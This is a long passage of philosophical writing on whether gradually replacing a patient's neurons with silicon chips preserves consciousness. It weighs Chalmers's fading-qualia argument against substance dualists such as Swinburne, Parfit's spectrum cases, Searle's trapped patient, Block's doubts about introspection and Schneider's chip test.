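Vera's soul may not have left, though. As Everitt (2000) explains in *Substance Dualism and Disembodied Existence*, Richard Swinburne thinks that two relations make a body mine. I can move it without first moving anything else, and what I perceive depends on its location and state. Sealed chips break the first relation, but they may leave the second intact if they can still affect the soul. Cutter's definition of ensoulment requires causal influence in only one direction, so Vera would count as ensouled. Everitt adds that if someone became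 totally paralysed and lost all their senses, we still wouldn't be tempted to say that the body was no longer theirs. Vera could still have her soul but be stuck in a body she can't control.

Chips that predict the soul's effects would avoid the change in behaviour. Suppose a physical state of the brain causes a state of the soul, which in turn causes the next physical state. If neither step involves chance, a chip could in principle compute the second physical state directly from the first and always get the same result. If the soul chooses freely between options that are all open to it, nobody could predict each choice, but a computer could still pick among Vera's options with the right probabilities.

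The choices would have to reach several chips at once. The three hand neurons all do the same thing about 73 percent of the time because they are following one choice. Three chips that act independently with even odds all agree only 25 percent of the time. If a computer makes one simulated choice and sends it to all three chips, and each follows it with probability 0.9, they agree 73 percent of the time again. The hand then moves normally, even if Vera's soul wanted to keep it still.

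In the operation Chalmers describes, each chip takes over the local work of one neuron. Reproducing a soul's effect on the neurons would be a bigger operation. A soul's choice presumably depends on what is happening all over the brain, so the chips would need a central computer to keep track of it all, and the surgeon would be replacing the soul as well as the neurons.

Chalmers's principle may imply that experience survives even this, because he doesn't say what the components of a functional organization must be made of. If the soul is one of them, and the computer copies its inner states closely enough, the new system is an isomorph of the old system, which included the soul. By organizational invariance, it has the same experiences. A substance dualist who thinks the soul is what has experiences can't accept this, so she has to reject the principle and deal with the argument for it. Saying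 that souls move neurons no longer helps her, since the patient now behaves normally at every stage, and she has to say whether experience fades or stops suddenly.

Open chips are the most hopeful option. If the soul acts by changing the odds of a tunnelling event, an engineer could try to give each chip a tunnelling event whose odds the soul could change, since electrons also tunnel in electronic components. But perhaps the soul can act only on living synapses, or only on whatever belongs to its own body. Interactionism by itself is consistent with any of these possibilities.

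If open chips worked, Vera would behave as before and would probably still be conscious. The functionalist's prediction would be right, but the dualist would say it was right because the soul stayed. We can't use Chalmers's argument to choose between these explanations, because they predict the same thing at each step of the surgery. Cutter's functional sufficiency even gives a dualist a reason to expect the soul to stay.

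Even if the soul could control a chip, a person might still not feel a headache. Descartes said that a soul lodged in a body like a pilot in a ship might be able to move the limbs, but that it must be joined to the body more closely to have sensations and appetites like ours. Being able to change a chip's odds of firing would give the soul a way to move the body, but to feel anything through the chip, the soul must also respond to what the chip does, and the engineer would have no idea how to arrange that.

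Before removing the rest of Vera's brain, the surgeon could at least check whether Vera can steer an open chip. She could put a single chip in Vera's head with no wires to any neuron, shield it from the brain's electrical and chemical signals, and ask Vera to try to make it fire on some trials and not on others. If nothing influences the chip and it fires half the time, it should do as Vera wishes in about 50 of 100 trials, and seldom in more than 60. If it follows her choices as her hand neuron did, it should do so in about 90.

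### Two identical machines

Cutter suggests a test that doesn't need a patient. Two computers that start in the same physical state run the same program on identical inputs, and the experimenter checks whether their outputs differ. If physical causes determine everything the computers do, the outputs should match. If the computers have souls with free will, we might expect the outputs to differ at least occasionally.

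They might match even if the computers have souls, since two souls in the same state could make the same choice. Cutter therefore gives an example in which someone starts with a credence of 0.5 that the machines have souls, thinks there is an even chance of different outputs if they do, and is certain of identical outputs if they don't. The probability of identical outputs is 0.5 × 0.5 if they have souls, plus 0.5 × 1 if they don't, which makes 0.75. After seeing identical outputs, her credence in souls should be

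(0.5 × 0.5) / 0.75 = 1/3

If the outputs differ, her credence should rise to 1, because she was certain that this could never happen without souls.

That certainty is too strong for real hardware. A stray particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and when a computer splits a long sum between several processors, the rounding can depend on which of them finishes first. Suppose that such noise makes a pair of soulless machines differ in one run out of ten. A pair with souls would also be subject to noise, so it would differ with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.55. After seeing different outputs, her credence in souls should be

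0.55 / (0.55 + 0.1) ≈ 0.85

If noise makes soulless machines differ half the time, the figure falls to 0.6. A match lowers her credence to one third in both cases, because noise reduces the chance of a match by the same proportion whether or not the machines have souls.

The choice of chip also affects the test. Sealed chips will nearly always give identical outputs, with or without a soul. If two machines with souls would differ in 2 percent of runs, a match should lower a tester's credence that they have souls from 0.5 to only about 0.495. Open chips contain chance events for a soul to influence, so two machines made of them will often differ even if no soul is involved.

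Chance can produce the sensible alternatives that a soul would presumably produce, so the way two machines' outputs differ may not show whether a soul is acting. A programmer can easily write a program that chooses at random between several sensible replies, and two machines running it might give different but equally reasonable answers to the same question.

Repeating the test many times would help if we knew how often soulless machines differ. The surgeon could build two spare copies of Vera's silicon brain and run them on a bench to measure how often noise makes them differ. She could then send one spare the same signals that Vera's brain receives, and see whether it differs from Vera's brain more often than the spares differed from each other. If it does, something other than ordinary noise may be affecting Vera's brain. But the spares have the same functional organization as Vera's brain,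 so if functional sufficiency is true, they have souls too, and the surgeon has no soulless brain to compare with Vera's.

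## Could an indivisible soul leave all at once?

If Vera behaves normally at every stage of the surgery, a dualist who expects her to end up feeling nothing has to say whether her experience fades or stops suddenly. Chalmers spends only a paragraph and a footnote on sudden loss, but a substance dualist may well want to defend it. If a soul has no parts, it can't leave gradually, so Vera would lose all of it at a single point in the surgery.

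On this view, nobody is ever wrong about what she feels. Vera's headache is as bad as she says until her soul leaves, and afterwards nobody is there to be mistaken. Sudden loss therefore avoids Chalmers's objection to cases like Joe's, and he admits that false claims are less puzzling "when all is dark inside".

### What follows from having no parts

Swinburne, in *I am My Soul*, a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, argues that the soul has no parts because survival is all or nothing, so the person who wakes up either is Vera or isn't. Brain tissue, memories and character all come in degrees, so he thinks none of them can make her Vera. He also holds that two things can't differ if they have all the same parts, with the same properties, arrangement and history. Once we know all that about a car in a car park, we know which car it is. He thinks we could know all that about a person's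 body and still not know who the person is, so a person must also have a part that isn't physical and doesn't come in degrees. Swinburne (2021), in *Response to Essays on Are We Bodies or Souls?*, adds that dividing a soul is logically impossible.

Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that Vera's experience would stop suddenly, because something without parts can still be affected more or less strongly. When Moses Mendelssohn argued that a soul without parts couldn't gradually cease to exist, Kant replied that it might still weaken by degrees. Cutter takes the union of soul and body to require a causal connection, and causal connections can weaken. If each neuron contributed a little to what Vera's soul felt, and the chips contributed nothing, her headache would fade one chip at a time while her soul remained whole. She would then be as wrong about her headache as Joe is. To rule this out,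 the dualist has to add that a soul with any connection to a working brain has every experience that the brain's activity calls for. Falling asleep isn't a counterexample, since brain activity changes then too.

An indivisible soul wouldn't necessarily leave, either. *Swinburne's New Soul* (Dew, 2014) discusses a case invented by Swinburne, in which surgeons replace a different tenth of a patient's brain each year with similar tissue from other brains, and the patient stays conscious throughout each operation. After ten years, none of the original brain is left. Swinburne thinks it at least logically possible that the patient is still the same person. Dew objects that this doesn't favour dualism, because a physicalist can point out that our bodies replace their own matter all the time while we remain conscious. The case uses living tissue, so it isn't a prediction about silicon, but it shows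 that someone can believe in indivisible souls and still think that a soul might stay through a complete replacement.

The dualist who gave a 0.75 chance that Vera would feel nothing might think that souls have no parts and that a soul has full experience for as long as it stays. If so, she can assign almost all of that 0.75 to sudden loss. But a soul's lack of parts gives her no reason to start with 0.75 rather than 0.1.

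### Slopes and jumps

Chalmers objects to a jump in the laws of nature because in all the basic laws we know of, one quantity depends smoothly on another. If you move two planets slightly further apart, the pull between them gets slightly weaker. But suppose there were a law on which Vera's experience stops when fewer than 40 percent of her neurons remain. A brain with 40 billion of its original 100 billion neurons would have full experience and a brain with one neuron fewer would have none, with nothing to explain why the threshold was 40 percent.

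Tipping points aren't a precedent, since Chalmers thinks their effects are continuous too. A slightly warmer patch of air might cause a storm that wouldn't otherwise have happened, but only because many gradual effects build on one another. He says "there is no way to compound continuity into discontinuity", so a real jump would have to be in the fundamental laws.

A slope can be extremely steep, though. Let *x* be the fraction of Vera's neurons that remain, and suppose that the vividness of her experience is

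1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − 0.4)))

This is close to 1 when *x* is well above 0.4 and close to 0 when *x* is well below it. The larger *k* is, the steeper the drop. If *k* is a trillion, vividness can fall from 99 percent to 1 percent during the replacement of a single neuron. A surgeon who replaced whole neurons would think the experience had stopped abruptly, although the law contains no jump. But if she paused halfway through replacing that neuron, her patient would be like Joe. Such a patient would be extremely rare, but Chalmers's argument requires only that he is possible.

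Mogensen discusses a more sophisticated attempt by Sebastián and Martínez, who in 2024 imagined that experience obeys the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here *H* is the vividness of the experience, and *L* depends on the number of active neurons. When *L* is 0, *H* can stay at 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, the steady value of *H* falls only to about 0.71. Below −0.25, the only steady value is 0, so *H* falls to 0. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think experience obeys an equation like this. He also points out that *H* still passes through every value on its way down, and that without further assumptions we can't say whether it falls quickly or slowly. Vera would be in Joe's position while *H* was falling.

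A better option for the substance dualist is to accept that the basic laws relate quantities smoothly, but point out that whether a brain has a soul isn't a quantity. Physics already has all-or-nothing events. A radioactive atom either decays or doesn't, and the law gives only the probability that it will decay in a given time. Suppose the surgeon replaces one percent of Vera's brain each day. If her soul is still there, the chance that it leaves is 0.1 percent on the first day, 0.2 percent on the second, and so on up to 10 percent on the hundredth. Then her soul is slightly more likely than not to have left by day 37, and the chance that it lasts all hundred days is about half a percent.

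This law has no threshold. Two patients with identical brains might lose their souls weeks apart, and no particular number of chips or molecules would determine when. Most of Chalmers's objections to sudden loss therefore don't apply. They also don't apply if God decides when each soul leaves, since then no law of nature has to determine it. But the example assumes that silicon endangers souls. Anyone seriously proposing such a law would need a reason why silicon should raise the chance of losing a soul at all, such as the hylomorphist's claim that chips aren't alive.

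### Parfit's spectrum

Many dualists accept sharp facts about persons for reasons unrelated to silicon. They disagree here with the philosopher Derek Parfit (1987), who described a range of cases he called the Physical Spectrum. Across this range, a future person has anywhere from all to none of the cells in Parfit's present brain and body, with exact duplicates replacing the rest.

Another of Parfit's spectrums changes the mind as well as the body, so that the person at the far end resembles Greta Garbo. As a Pomona College course page explains, you would survive the loss of a few cells and memories, but someone like Garbo with only a few of your cells and memories wouldn't be you. In the middle, there seems to be no way to say whether the person is you. Parfit was arguing against Bernard Williams, who thought that questions about personal identity must have determinate answers. Parfit had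 already argued in *Personal identity* (1971) that identity is all or nothing only in its logic and is by nature a matter of degree.

Like Chalmers, Parfit relies on the thought that one cell can't make all the difference. Swinburne rejects this thought about persons, though he agrees that it is hard to say where survival ends. Suppose a theory says that you survive if surgeons replace up to 10 percent of your brain in five years, but no more. No experiment could show that this theory was better than one with a slightly different limit. Parfit avoids the problem by allowing a later person to be partly you. In reply, Swinburne imagines that a surgeon gives 70 percent of Alexandra's brain to Alex, who will have a happy life, and 30 percent to Sandra, who will have a miserable one. If Alexandra will be partly each of them, he argues, she should expect a life that is partly happy and partly miserable,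 but nobody will have such a life.

Parfit could reply that being partly Alex doesn't mean having a share of Alex's happiness. Swinburne's more basic conviction is that there is surely a truth about whether Alexandra survives. William Hasker calls this "persuasion, not argument", and Swinburne concedes that he meant the remark only to point out how implausible the alternative seems. Still, many people share the conviction, and dualists didn't invent it to escape Chalmers. Anyone who shares it and also thinks that the person at the far end of a spectrum is someone else already accepts that one cell can determine who is there. It is then a short step to accepting that one chip can determine whether anyone is there, at least for a dualist who thinks that both depend on the soul.

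Swinburne's complaint about arbitrary limits applies to the claim that a person stops existing when surgeons have replaced 10 percent of her brain, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the claim that her soul leaves then. A theory of personal identity is about what being the same person *is*, so we can reasonably expect it to explain why the limit falls where it does. A claim about when souls leave is more like a law of nature, and laws contain numbers that nobody can explain, such as the strength of gravity. Chalmers could reply that the strength of gravity belongs to a smooth law and isn't a cut-off. So the dualist can accept an unexplained number, but she still has to defend a sudden change or accept that the soul leaves by chance.

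### When souls arrive and leave

Dualists also believe in sudden changes that happen to everyone. Swinburne thinks a fetus becomes conscious at about six months and that we have no good reason to think it has a soul before then. Other dualists say the soul arrives at conception. Either way, a soul without parts must arrive all at once, even though the body develops gradually. Swinburne thinks fetuses cause souls so predictably that a law is probably responsible. Unless that law works by chance, some very small physical change determines whether a fetus has a soul.

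Dying is usually gradual too, since cells fail over minutes or hours, and most dualists think the soul has left by the end. Evolution raises the same issue. Swinburne thinks it improbable that invertebrates have souls, so at some point in our ancestry an animal with a soul presumably had parents without one. A dualist who accepts all this can reply to Chalmers that the kind of jump he objects to has already happened to her, and that another will happen when she dies.

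A functionalist will reply that in all these cases the body's functioning changes. A six-month fetus has a more capable brain than a three-month one, and a dying brain stops working. Chalmers makes the same point about falling asleep. Vera's functioning stays the same throughout, so births and deaths are no precedent for her losing her soul.

This reply doesn't answer the objection to discontinuous laws, that a tiny physical change shouldn't make the difference between full experience and none. But when a dying patient's soul leaves, the change in functioning may also be tiny, because one more failing cell hardly affects what her brain can do. A sudden jump is no more incredible in Vera's operating theatre than at a deathbed. Chalmers can count such jumps against indivisible souls, but people who already believe in these souls have less reason to be troubled by one more jump.

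The functionalist's reply is much stronger against a dualist who takes deaths as evidence that Vera's soul would leave. When a person dies, her brain stops functioning and her tissue stops living, so deaths fit a rule that ties souls to functioning as well as one that ties them to living tissue. If a dualist gave each rule a probability of 0.5 before thinking about deaths, she should still give each 0.5 afterwards. Cutter's proposal, that a soul joins any body fit to have one, is closer to the rule about functioning. It allows for thresholds, but Vera never crosses one, because her body is as fit for a soul at the end of the surgery as at the beginning.

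### Could it be indeterminate whether she is conscious?

Mogensen shows how people who think consciousness requires biology might avoid both fading and sudden loss. Suppose Vera's experience before the surgery is a certain pattern of activity across her brain. The pattern stays the same as the chips go in, but it becomes less and less clearly a pattern of *brain* activity, because our concept of a brain doesn't specify how much of one can be silicon. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace tiny pieces of bronze with gold until no bronze is left. At some point it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of Plato.

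Similarly, Vera definitely has her original headache at the start. Halfway through, it is indeterminate whether she has that headache, though she definitely doesn't have a milder one instead. By the end, she definitely has no headache. Unlike Joe, she is never definitely conscious and wrong about what she feels.

To show that no chip ends her experience either, Mogensen uses theories on which borderline statements are neither true nor false. One such theory considers every acceptable way of making "brain" precise, and counts a statement as true only if all of them make it true. Suppose that the acceptable definitions require anything from 30 to 70 percent neurons. When 60 percent of Vera's neurons remain, three quarters of that range counts what she has as a brain. When 40 percent remain, only one quarter does. So "Vera has a headache" becomes gradually less true, but there is no chip of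 which it is true that she had a headache before it and none afterwards. (It does come out true that *some* chip makes the difference, because each precise definition puts the boundary somewhere. Mogensen admits this may worry people.)

The reply requires that the pattern be either conscious as a whole or not conscious at all. Suppose the surgeon first replaced all the neurons that handle vision and left the rest alone. We might then expect Vera to go blind while insisting that she could see, which would make hers a case like Joe's. Mogensen answers that the parts of the pattern are conscious only because they belong to the whole, and he notes that Chalmers, with some caveats, accepts a similar view of experience.

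Someone who believes in indivisible souls can't easily use this reply. A bronze statue can be a borderline case because it has many parts and nobody has decided how many of them must be bronze, but a soul without parts can't be borderline in this way. Substance dualists think the soul has the headache, or at least enables Vera to have it, so on their view whether she has one doesn't depend on how we use the word "brain".

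The dualist might say instead that the *union* of soul and body is vague. If only a few neurons still affected Vera's soul, perhaps it would be indeterminate whether the body was still hers. But her soul could definitely have a headache even if it were indeterminate which body, if any, belonged to it. A dualist who says it is indeterminate whether Vera herself is there gives up the conviction that there is always a truth about who survives, which was one of the dualist's best grounds for accepting sudden loss. Mogensen finds a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life incredible, given how gradually life evolved, but a believer in indivisible souls has already accepted such a boundary.

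A dualist can get more help from Mogensen's defence of sudden loss, which he offers to people who think that vague words have sharp boundaries we can't discover. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing less hard each time, the writing gets fainter, but the sentence describes equally bright socks every time until there is no sentence left. A dualist could say that the connection between Vera's brain and her soul weakens in the same way, while her headache stays just as sharp until the connection breaks. But on the view Mogensen is defending, experience ends at a particular chip because that is where the patient stops having a brain. The dualist would still have to explain why the connection to the soul breaks there.

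### Flipping the switch

Suppose that Vera keeps her soul only while enough of her neurons remain, and that replacing one particular neuron with a chip takes her below the threshold. The surgeon keeps that neuron alive in a dish and fits a switch that connects either the neuron or the chip to the rest of her brain. Flipping the switch should turn Vera's experience off and on, which Chalmers finds implausible.

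It would at least be unsurprising if Vera failed to notice. Mogensen mentions a serious hypothesis that ordinary experience consists of separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, we would never notice the gaps, because nobody is there to register them. Vera's case is therefore easier to believe than the one in which an apple changes from red to blue, because the person in that case is conscious the whole time.

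Vera might still have false beliefs afterwards. If she is looking at an apple and the surgeon switches to the chip for ten seconds, her brain stores the usual traces of that time, and she will probably seem to remember it when her experience returns. Her mistake is milder than Joe's because it is about the past, and people who nod off in a lecture often insist that they were awake. But if the switch spends half of a one-hour period in each position, she will remember an hour of experience after having had only thirty minutes.

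Whether a soul returns depends on how souls and brains are related. If the threshold works the same way in both directions, a soul returns whenever the neuron takes over, even if the surgeon flips the switch a hundred times a second. If souls leave by chance, as atoms decay, restoring the neuron might do nothing. Or a brain might need more neurons to regain a soul than to keep one. In the equation from Sebastián and Martínez, once *H* has collapsed to 0, raising *L* slightly above −0.25 similarly doesn't restore it, because 0 remains stable until *L* rises above 0. Vera's soul might leave at one chip and return only after the surgeon had put back many neurons. In that case, switching a single neuron back and forth wouldn't turn her experience on and off.

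Swinburne's remarks about sleep suggest that Vera's soul might not leave when the surgeon switches to the chip. He thinks that a sleeper keeps her soul because it is easy to wake her, but that if nobody could wake her, her soul would no longer have any connection with her body. By this standard, Vera keeps her soul, because switching back is an easy way to wake her. She is unconscious, even though her body is sitting up and talking about the apple. If a nurse then threw away the neuron in the dish, nothing in Vera's head would change, but nobody could wake her any more. Her soul would have to leave at that moment, unless the hospital could find another neuron.

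## Would the person notice, and would the report count?

Suppose the surgeon has replaced Vera's visual cortex with chips and nothing else. A nurse holds up an apple and asks what she sees, and Vera says "I see red". Nobody doubts that she is conscious, since the rest of her brain is alive and she can smell the apple and feel the pillow behind her head. But someone who thinks that chips can't support experience has to explain why she says she sees red.

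Perhaps her visual experience has faded or gone and she sincerely believes it hasn't. She would then be like Chalmers's Joe, at least in her beliefs about what she sees. Perhaps she knows she is blind but can't make her mouth say so. Or perhaps she sees red just as she did last week. In each case she would say the same things and pass any eye test, because the chips still send the rest of her brain information about colours and shapes.

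### Searle's trapped patient

The idea that the patient knows but can't say so comes from Searle's 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. Doctors hold up a red object and ask her what she sees. She wants to cry out that she is going totally blind, but she hears her own voice say, out of her control, "I see a red object in front of me." As the surgery continues, her experience shrinks to nothing, but her behaviour never changes. Unlike Joe, this patient has true beliefs about her experience, but they have no effect on what she does.

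Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could account for these beliefs. She now believes that she can't see, wants to cry out, and is amazed, and something in her brain ought to correspond to these new states. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before the surgery, when they helped to support the belief that she could see. The chips might support the new belief, but Searle would hardly accept that silicon can think. The remaining possibility is that neurons and chips interact to produce a new belief without changing a single signal, which Chalmers thinks would be magic.

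He also thinks that the size of the change matters. It might seem barely plausible that silicon could turn a few experiences from red to blue. It is much harder to believe that it could turn the thought "Nice basketball game" into "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" while the brain works exactly as before. The rule linking brains to thoughts would have to be very arbitrary if a pattern of activity that came with delight in neurons came with despair in silicon.

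This is a good reply to Searle, who thinks that the brain alone causes consciousness and so can't attribute the belief to anything else. It is a weaker reply to a dualist who thinks that beliefs belong to the soul. On this view, the visual cortex used to give Vera's soul what it needed in order to see. The chips don't, perhaps because nothing made of silicon can affect a soul. The soul notices that everything has gone dark and concludes that it can no longer see, and no neuron has to behave differently for this to happen.

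### Why doesn't she say so?

But the surgeon has replaced only Vera's visual cortex. Her original neurons still control her speech. If her soul could act on them last week to ask for tea, it should be able to act on them today to say that she is blind. If speech were blocked, she could shake her head or push the apple away. Searle's patient can't do any of this, even though the surgeon hasn't touched the parts of her brain that control these actions. An interactionist would need to explain why losing one's sight to a chip should also stop the soul from controlling speech, when people who lose their sight in other ways can usually say so.

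An interactionist who holds that beliefs belong to the soul should therefore expect Vera to protest. If she does, she isn't trapped, and the surgeon can stop.

A soul that can't act on the body would fit Searle's description much better. But such a soul could never have acted on the body. When Vera said "I see red" before the operation, her brain alone produced the words, and it would have produced them whatever her soul was seeing. The dualist can explain one misleading report this way, but only by making everyone's reports independent of what their souls experience.

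The dualist might change the order of the surgery. Suppose the surgeon first replaces the areas for speech and movement with chips that no soul can influence, and then replaces the visual cortex. Vera's soul would lose control of her body before it lost its sight, so it could be trapped. But her conversation should have gone wrong as soon as her choices stopped reaching her mouth. Chips that predict what her soul would choose, and act on it, could prevent this. But if they were accurate, they would predict that a soul in the dark would want to shout that it was blind, and they would make her shout it. To produce the calm report of sight that Searle describes, the surgeon would have to build chips that predict the choices of a soul that can still see. Vera would then hear the chips imitate her. This story is not contradictory, but it is far from what people have in mind when they imagine replacing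 neurons with parts that do the same work.

### What injured brains show

Brain injuries make it hard to accept what the dualist has assumed so far, that a soul can form and keep a belief without help from the brain.

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hold a conversation and recall much of his youth, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. If souls kept their own memories, his should have remembered the doctors he had met that morning. A dualist can say that his soul did remember but couldn't express the memory through his damaged brain, as a pianist can't play a tune on a broken piano. But in transient global amnesia, a person stops forming new memories for some hours, often repeating the same question, and then recovers. The patient's brain can express memories again by then, but the patient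 still can't say what happened during those hours.

This won't surprise the many substance dualists who think that a soul joined to a body needs the brain's help to think. But their view undermines the dualist's defence of Searle's story. If Vera's soul needs her brain's help to believe that she is blind, her brain has to do something to provide that help, yet it is doing only what it did when she could see. Chalmers's question about where the new belief could fit therefore arises again, even if a belief is ultimately a state of the soul.

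A more modest dualist might say that the soul needs the brain to remember and reason, but not to notice what it is experiencing now. Molaison could presumably notice a headache while he had it. Vera's soul might likewise notice the dark from moment to moment, even if it soon forgot.

Anton syndrome, which Mogensen brings up against Chalmers, is also evidence against the idea that a soul would simply notice the dark. People with the syndrome have been blinded by brain damage but insist that they can see. They can also talk, so an interactionist can't easily say that their souls have noticed but can't tell anyone. Noticing that one has gone blind seems to require a part of the brain that has stopped working in these patients.

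The dualist could answer that such patients aren't in the dark at all because they are hallucinating a scene. A similar condition makes that answer harder to give. In anosognosia for hemiplegia, one side of the patient's body is paralysed and she doesn't recognise it. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, describes patients who, when someone asks them to raise the paralysed arm, fail to raise it and say that they are moving it. They can see perfectly well that it is lying still. Block cites work by Fotopoulou and colleagues, who argue that hallucination probably isn't the explanation here. (He has watched many videos of these patients, and he admits that in none of them does anyone ask directly whether it feels to the patient as if the arm is moving.)

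These cases don't refute the existence of souls, since one can describe a soul that fits all of them. But that soul would depend on the brain even to recognise what it was experiencing, so it could hardly work out that Vera had gone blind. This pushes a dualist who wants to say that Vera has lost her sight back towards saying that she doesn't know it.

### Is there something wrong with Joe?

Chalmers isn't worried by patients who deny their blindness, because he thinks that they, unlike Joe, can no longer form beliefs properly. He says that "anything goes" in that condition, and that a patient might as well believe he is Napoleon.

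This makes the patients sound more generally deluded than they are. Block notes that people who deny one deficit may complain about others, so the failure can be quite specific. Mogensen thinks Chalmers needs to explain why Joe's unnoticed blindness should be so much harder to accept than that of real people with Anton syndrome.

Chalmers's explanation is that something is wrong with the patients and nothing is wrong with Joe. Block thinks something is wrong with Joe, because his introspection fails so badly. One normal function of an experience of pink is to enable a person to judge that she is seeing something pink. Joe's pink experience doesn't do this. He judges that he is seeing bright red, and he would say no if you suggested pink.

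Chalmers calls Joe healthy because the parts of his brain affect one another just as they do in a healthy brain. That is one sense of "working properly", but it ignores what Joe's states feel like. Suppose a mechanic replaces the float in a car's empty fuel tank with a device that always signals "full". The wiring and the needle do exactly what they did when the tank was full. The gauge works properly in one sense, but in another it is broken, because the tank is empty. Block sees no neutral reason to judge Joe only by how the parts of his brain affect one another. He thinks that choice relies on functionalism, which the argument was supposed to support.

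Adding Joe's condition to a list of exceptions doesn't settle anything either. We might say that introspection is reliable except when people are distracted, deceiving themselves, and so on, but the dispute is over whether having chips in place of visual neurons is another such exception.

Chalmers can restate his point without assuming functionalism. When people are badly wrong about their own experience, their brains generally process information in an unusual way. Mogensen contrasts Vera's kind of case with people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex. Their overall pattern of brain activity lacks the visual information, so the rest of the brain could detect the loss. Vera's brain still has that information. Her mistake would be the first to involve no difference in processing at all, and one can find that suspicious whether or not one accepts functionalism.

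Block answers that people's past record of accurate reports may not apply to Joe. He illustrates this with a theory he doesn't take very seriously, on which consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help cells keep their shape. If the theory is true, microtubules are involved whenever ordinary people accurately report what they feel. Joe's reports come partly from chips that have no microtubules, so the accuracy of everyone else's reports is no reason to trust his. Block uses the same argument to defend his own view that experience depends on something about our biology, perhaps the brain's mixture of electrical and chemical activity. A dualist can use it too, because she believes that every person who has ever given an accurate report had a soul joined to a brain made entirely of neurons.

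The record can't prove Chalmers right, but he never claimed proof. Block imagines texting himself that he has just run out of milk. The text is evidence that he had milk, though it would be misleading if the world had begun a fraction of a second ago with the text already in it. He takes this to show that even massive error is possible. Chalmers uses nearly the same example to argue instead that we should take unnoticed changes in experience no more seriously than the idea that the world is five minutes old. If Joe's case is only as likely as that, it doesn't threaten Chalmers's argument.

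Joe's case is surely more likely than the world being new, because we have no independent reason to think the world is new, but a person might have reasons to think that chips can't support sight. Hylomorphists do, since they think a lifeless chip can't take part in Vera's seeing. It is hard to say how much Joe's mistake should count against hylomorphists. Mogensen agrees with Block that Chalmers's assumption about introspection needs a firmer basis, but he also finds Joe's case intuitively bizarre and wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way to repair the argument.

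Mogensen adds that some theories of consciousness make Joe look less strange. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, activity confined to the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience, even if the person can't report it. Healthy people could then have experiences they can't report. Their gap between experience and report would still be smaller than Joe's, because they would only fail to report something they experienced, while Joe stares at a basketball player's shirt and insists that a murky pink is bright red.

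### If experience has no effects

Epiphenomenalists deny that experiences cause anything physical. They think physical causes already explain everything the body does, and they don't want to say that Vera's words have two complete sets of causes. In their view, if Vera hit her thumb with a hammer, the activity in her nerves would make her swear just as loudly even if she felt no pain.

The three accounts of "I see red" then differ only in what is going on in Vera's mind, and no behavior could help us choose between them. The same would have been true before the surgery, because her living brain would have made her say "I see red" even if she had been experiencing blue, or nothing. Someone who defends epiphenomenalism in a book also has to admit that the experiences she describes in it did not affect what she wrote.

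She can still reply that reports are good evidence in ordinary life. A drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, so we can rely on the barometer to predict the storm even though neither causes the other. In the same way, Vera's nerves cause both the pain and the swearing, so we can infer the pain when we hear the swearing.

That is a fair defence of reports from people with ordinary brains, but it depends on knowing that whatever produces the words also produces the experience. In Vera's case, that is what we want to find out. The chips now produce her words, and we can't tell from her words whether the chips also produce experience.

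Epiphenomenalism also raises a question about how Vera knows she is in pain. If her belief that she is in pain is a state of her brain, the pain didn't cause it, and she would have had the same belief without the pain. An epiphenomenalist who is also a substance dualist can partly answer this. Epiphenomenalism says only that the mind affects nothing physical, so a pain in the soul could still cause a belief in the soul. But this answer doesn't extend to memory, because Vera's brain stores her memories, as the injuries suggest, and yesterday's pain left no mark on her brain. When she recalls it today, she is relying on a record that would be the same if she had felt nothing.

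If experiences have no effects, it is also surprising that they suit their causes so well, for example that burns hurt. A person whose burns felt delightful would pull her hand off the stove just as quickly if pain did nothing, so natural selection would not favor painful burns over delightful ones. An epiphenomenalist has to attribute the match to the laws that link brains to experience.

An epiphenomenalist who wants to trust what people say about their feelings has a reason to favor Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance. If experience and people's reports of it both depend on functional organization, they will occur together wherever that organization does. If experience depends on biochemistry instead, the reports are accurate only while the biochemistry and the organization happen to occur together. But her wish to trust the reports is hardly evidence that the principle is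 true.

### Schneider's chip test

In a 2019 book, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a test of whether chips can support conscious experience, which Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. Doctors temporarily suppress activity in a small region of a person's brain and have a chip take over that region's function. The person then introspects and reports whether any part of her experience has disappeared. If she reports a loss, the doctors stop; otherwise, they move on to the next region. If they can replace the whole brain without any loss that she can detect, Schneider thinks we have good reason to believe that the silicon brain is conscious.

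Carbon and silicon differ chemically in ways that matter to life, so Schneider thinks they might also differ in ways that matter to consciousness. She also points out that a lot of sophisticated processing in our brains goes on without any experience, as when someone drives a familiar car. A silicon brain might do all its processing that way. So she wouldn't trust a person with an entirely silicon brain who said he was still conscious, though she would trust someone with a single small chip, whose brain is otherwise alive.

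A reported loss would not be conclusive, because the wiring might be at fault. Only a long record of failures would justify blaming the silicon. Schneider also thinks it is clear that her chips would differ from neurons on a very small scale, so the patient might notice something that Vera, as a true functional isomorph, could not.

Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the test has an "audience problem". People who are already confident that silicon can support consciousness don't need it, and people who doubt this should also doubt the patient's reports. Udell and Schwitzgebel imagine a brain with a part that handles introspection by sending queries to other regions and reading the replies. Suppose doctors replace the region that normally hosts the feeling of thirst with a chip that sends the same replies the living region would have sent. After careful thought, the patient tells the doctors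 that she still feels thirsty. She would have said this whether or not the chip supports any feeling of thirst, so anyone who was worried about silicon before the test should still be worried.

They know that real introspection is more complicated than a module sending queries, but the example depends only on introspection drawing on what other regions send and a well-made chip sending the same thing.

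The test doesn't work even if genuine introspection can't be wrong. Some philosophers hold that it can't, because the experience is itself part of the judgment, as when one thinks "I am feeling *this*". On that view, a patient whose thirst has gone isn't introspecting when she says that she is thirsty. She is doing something else that sounds the same, and neither she nor the doctors can tell the difference.

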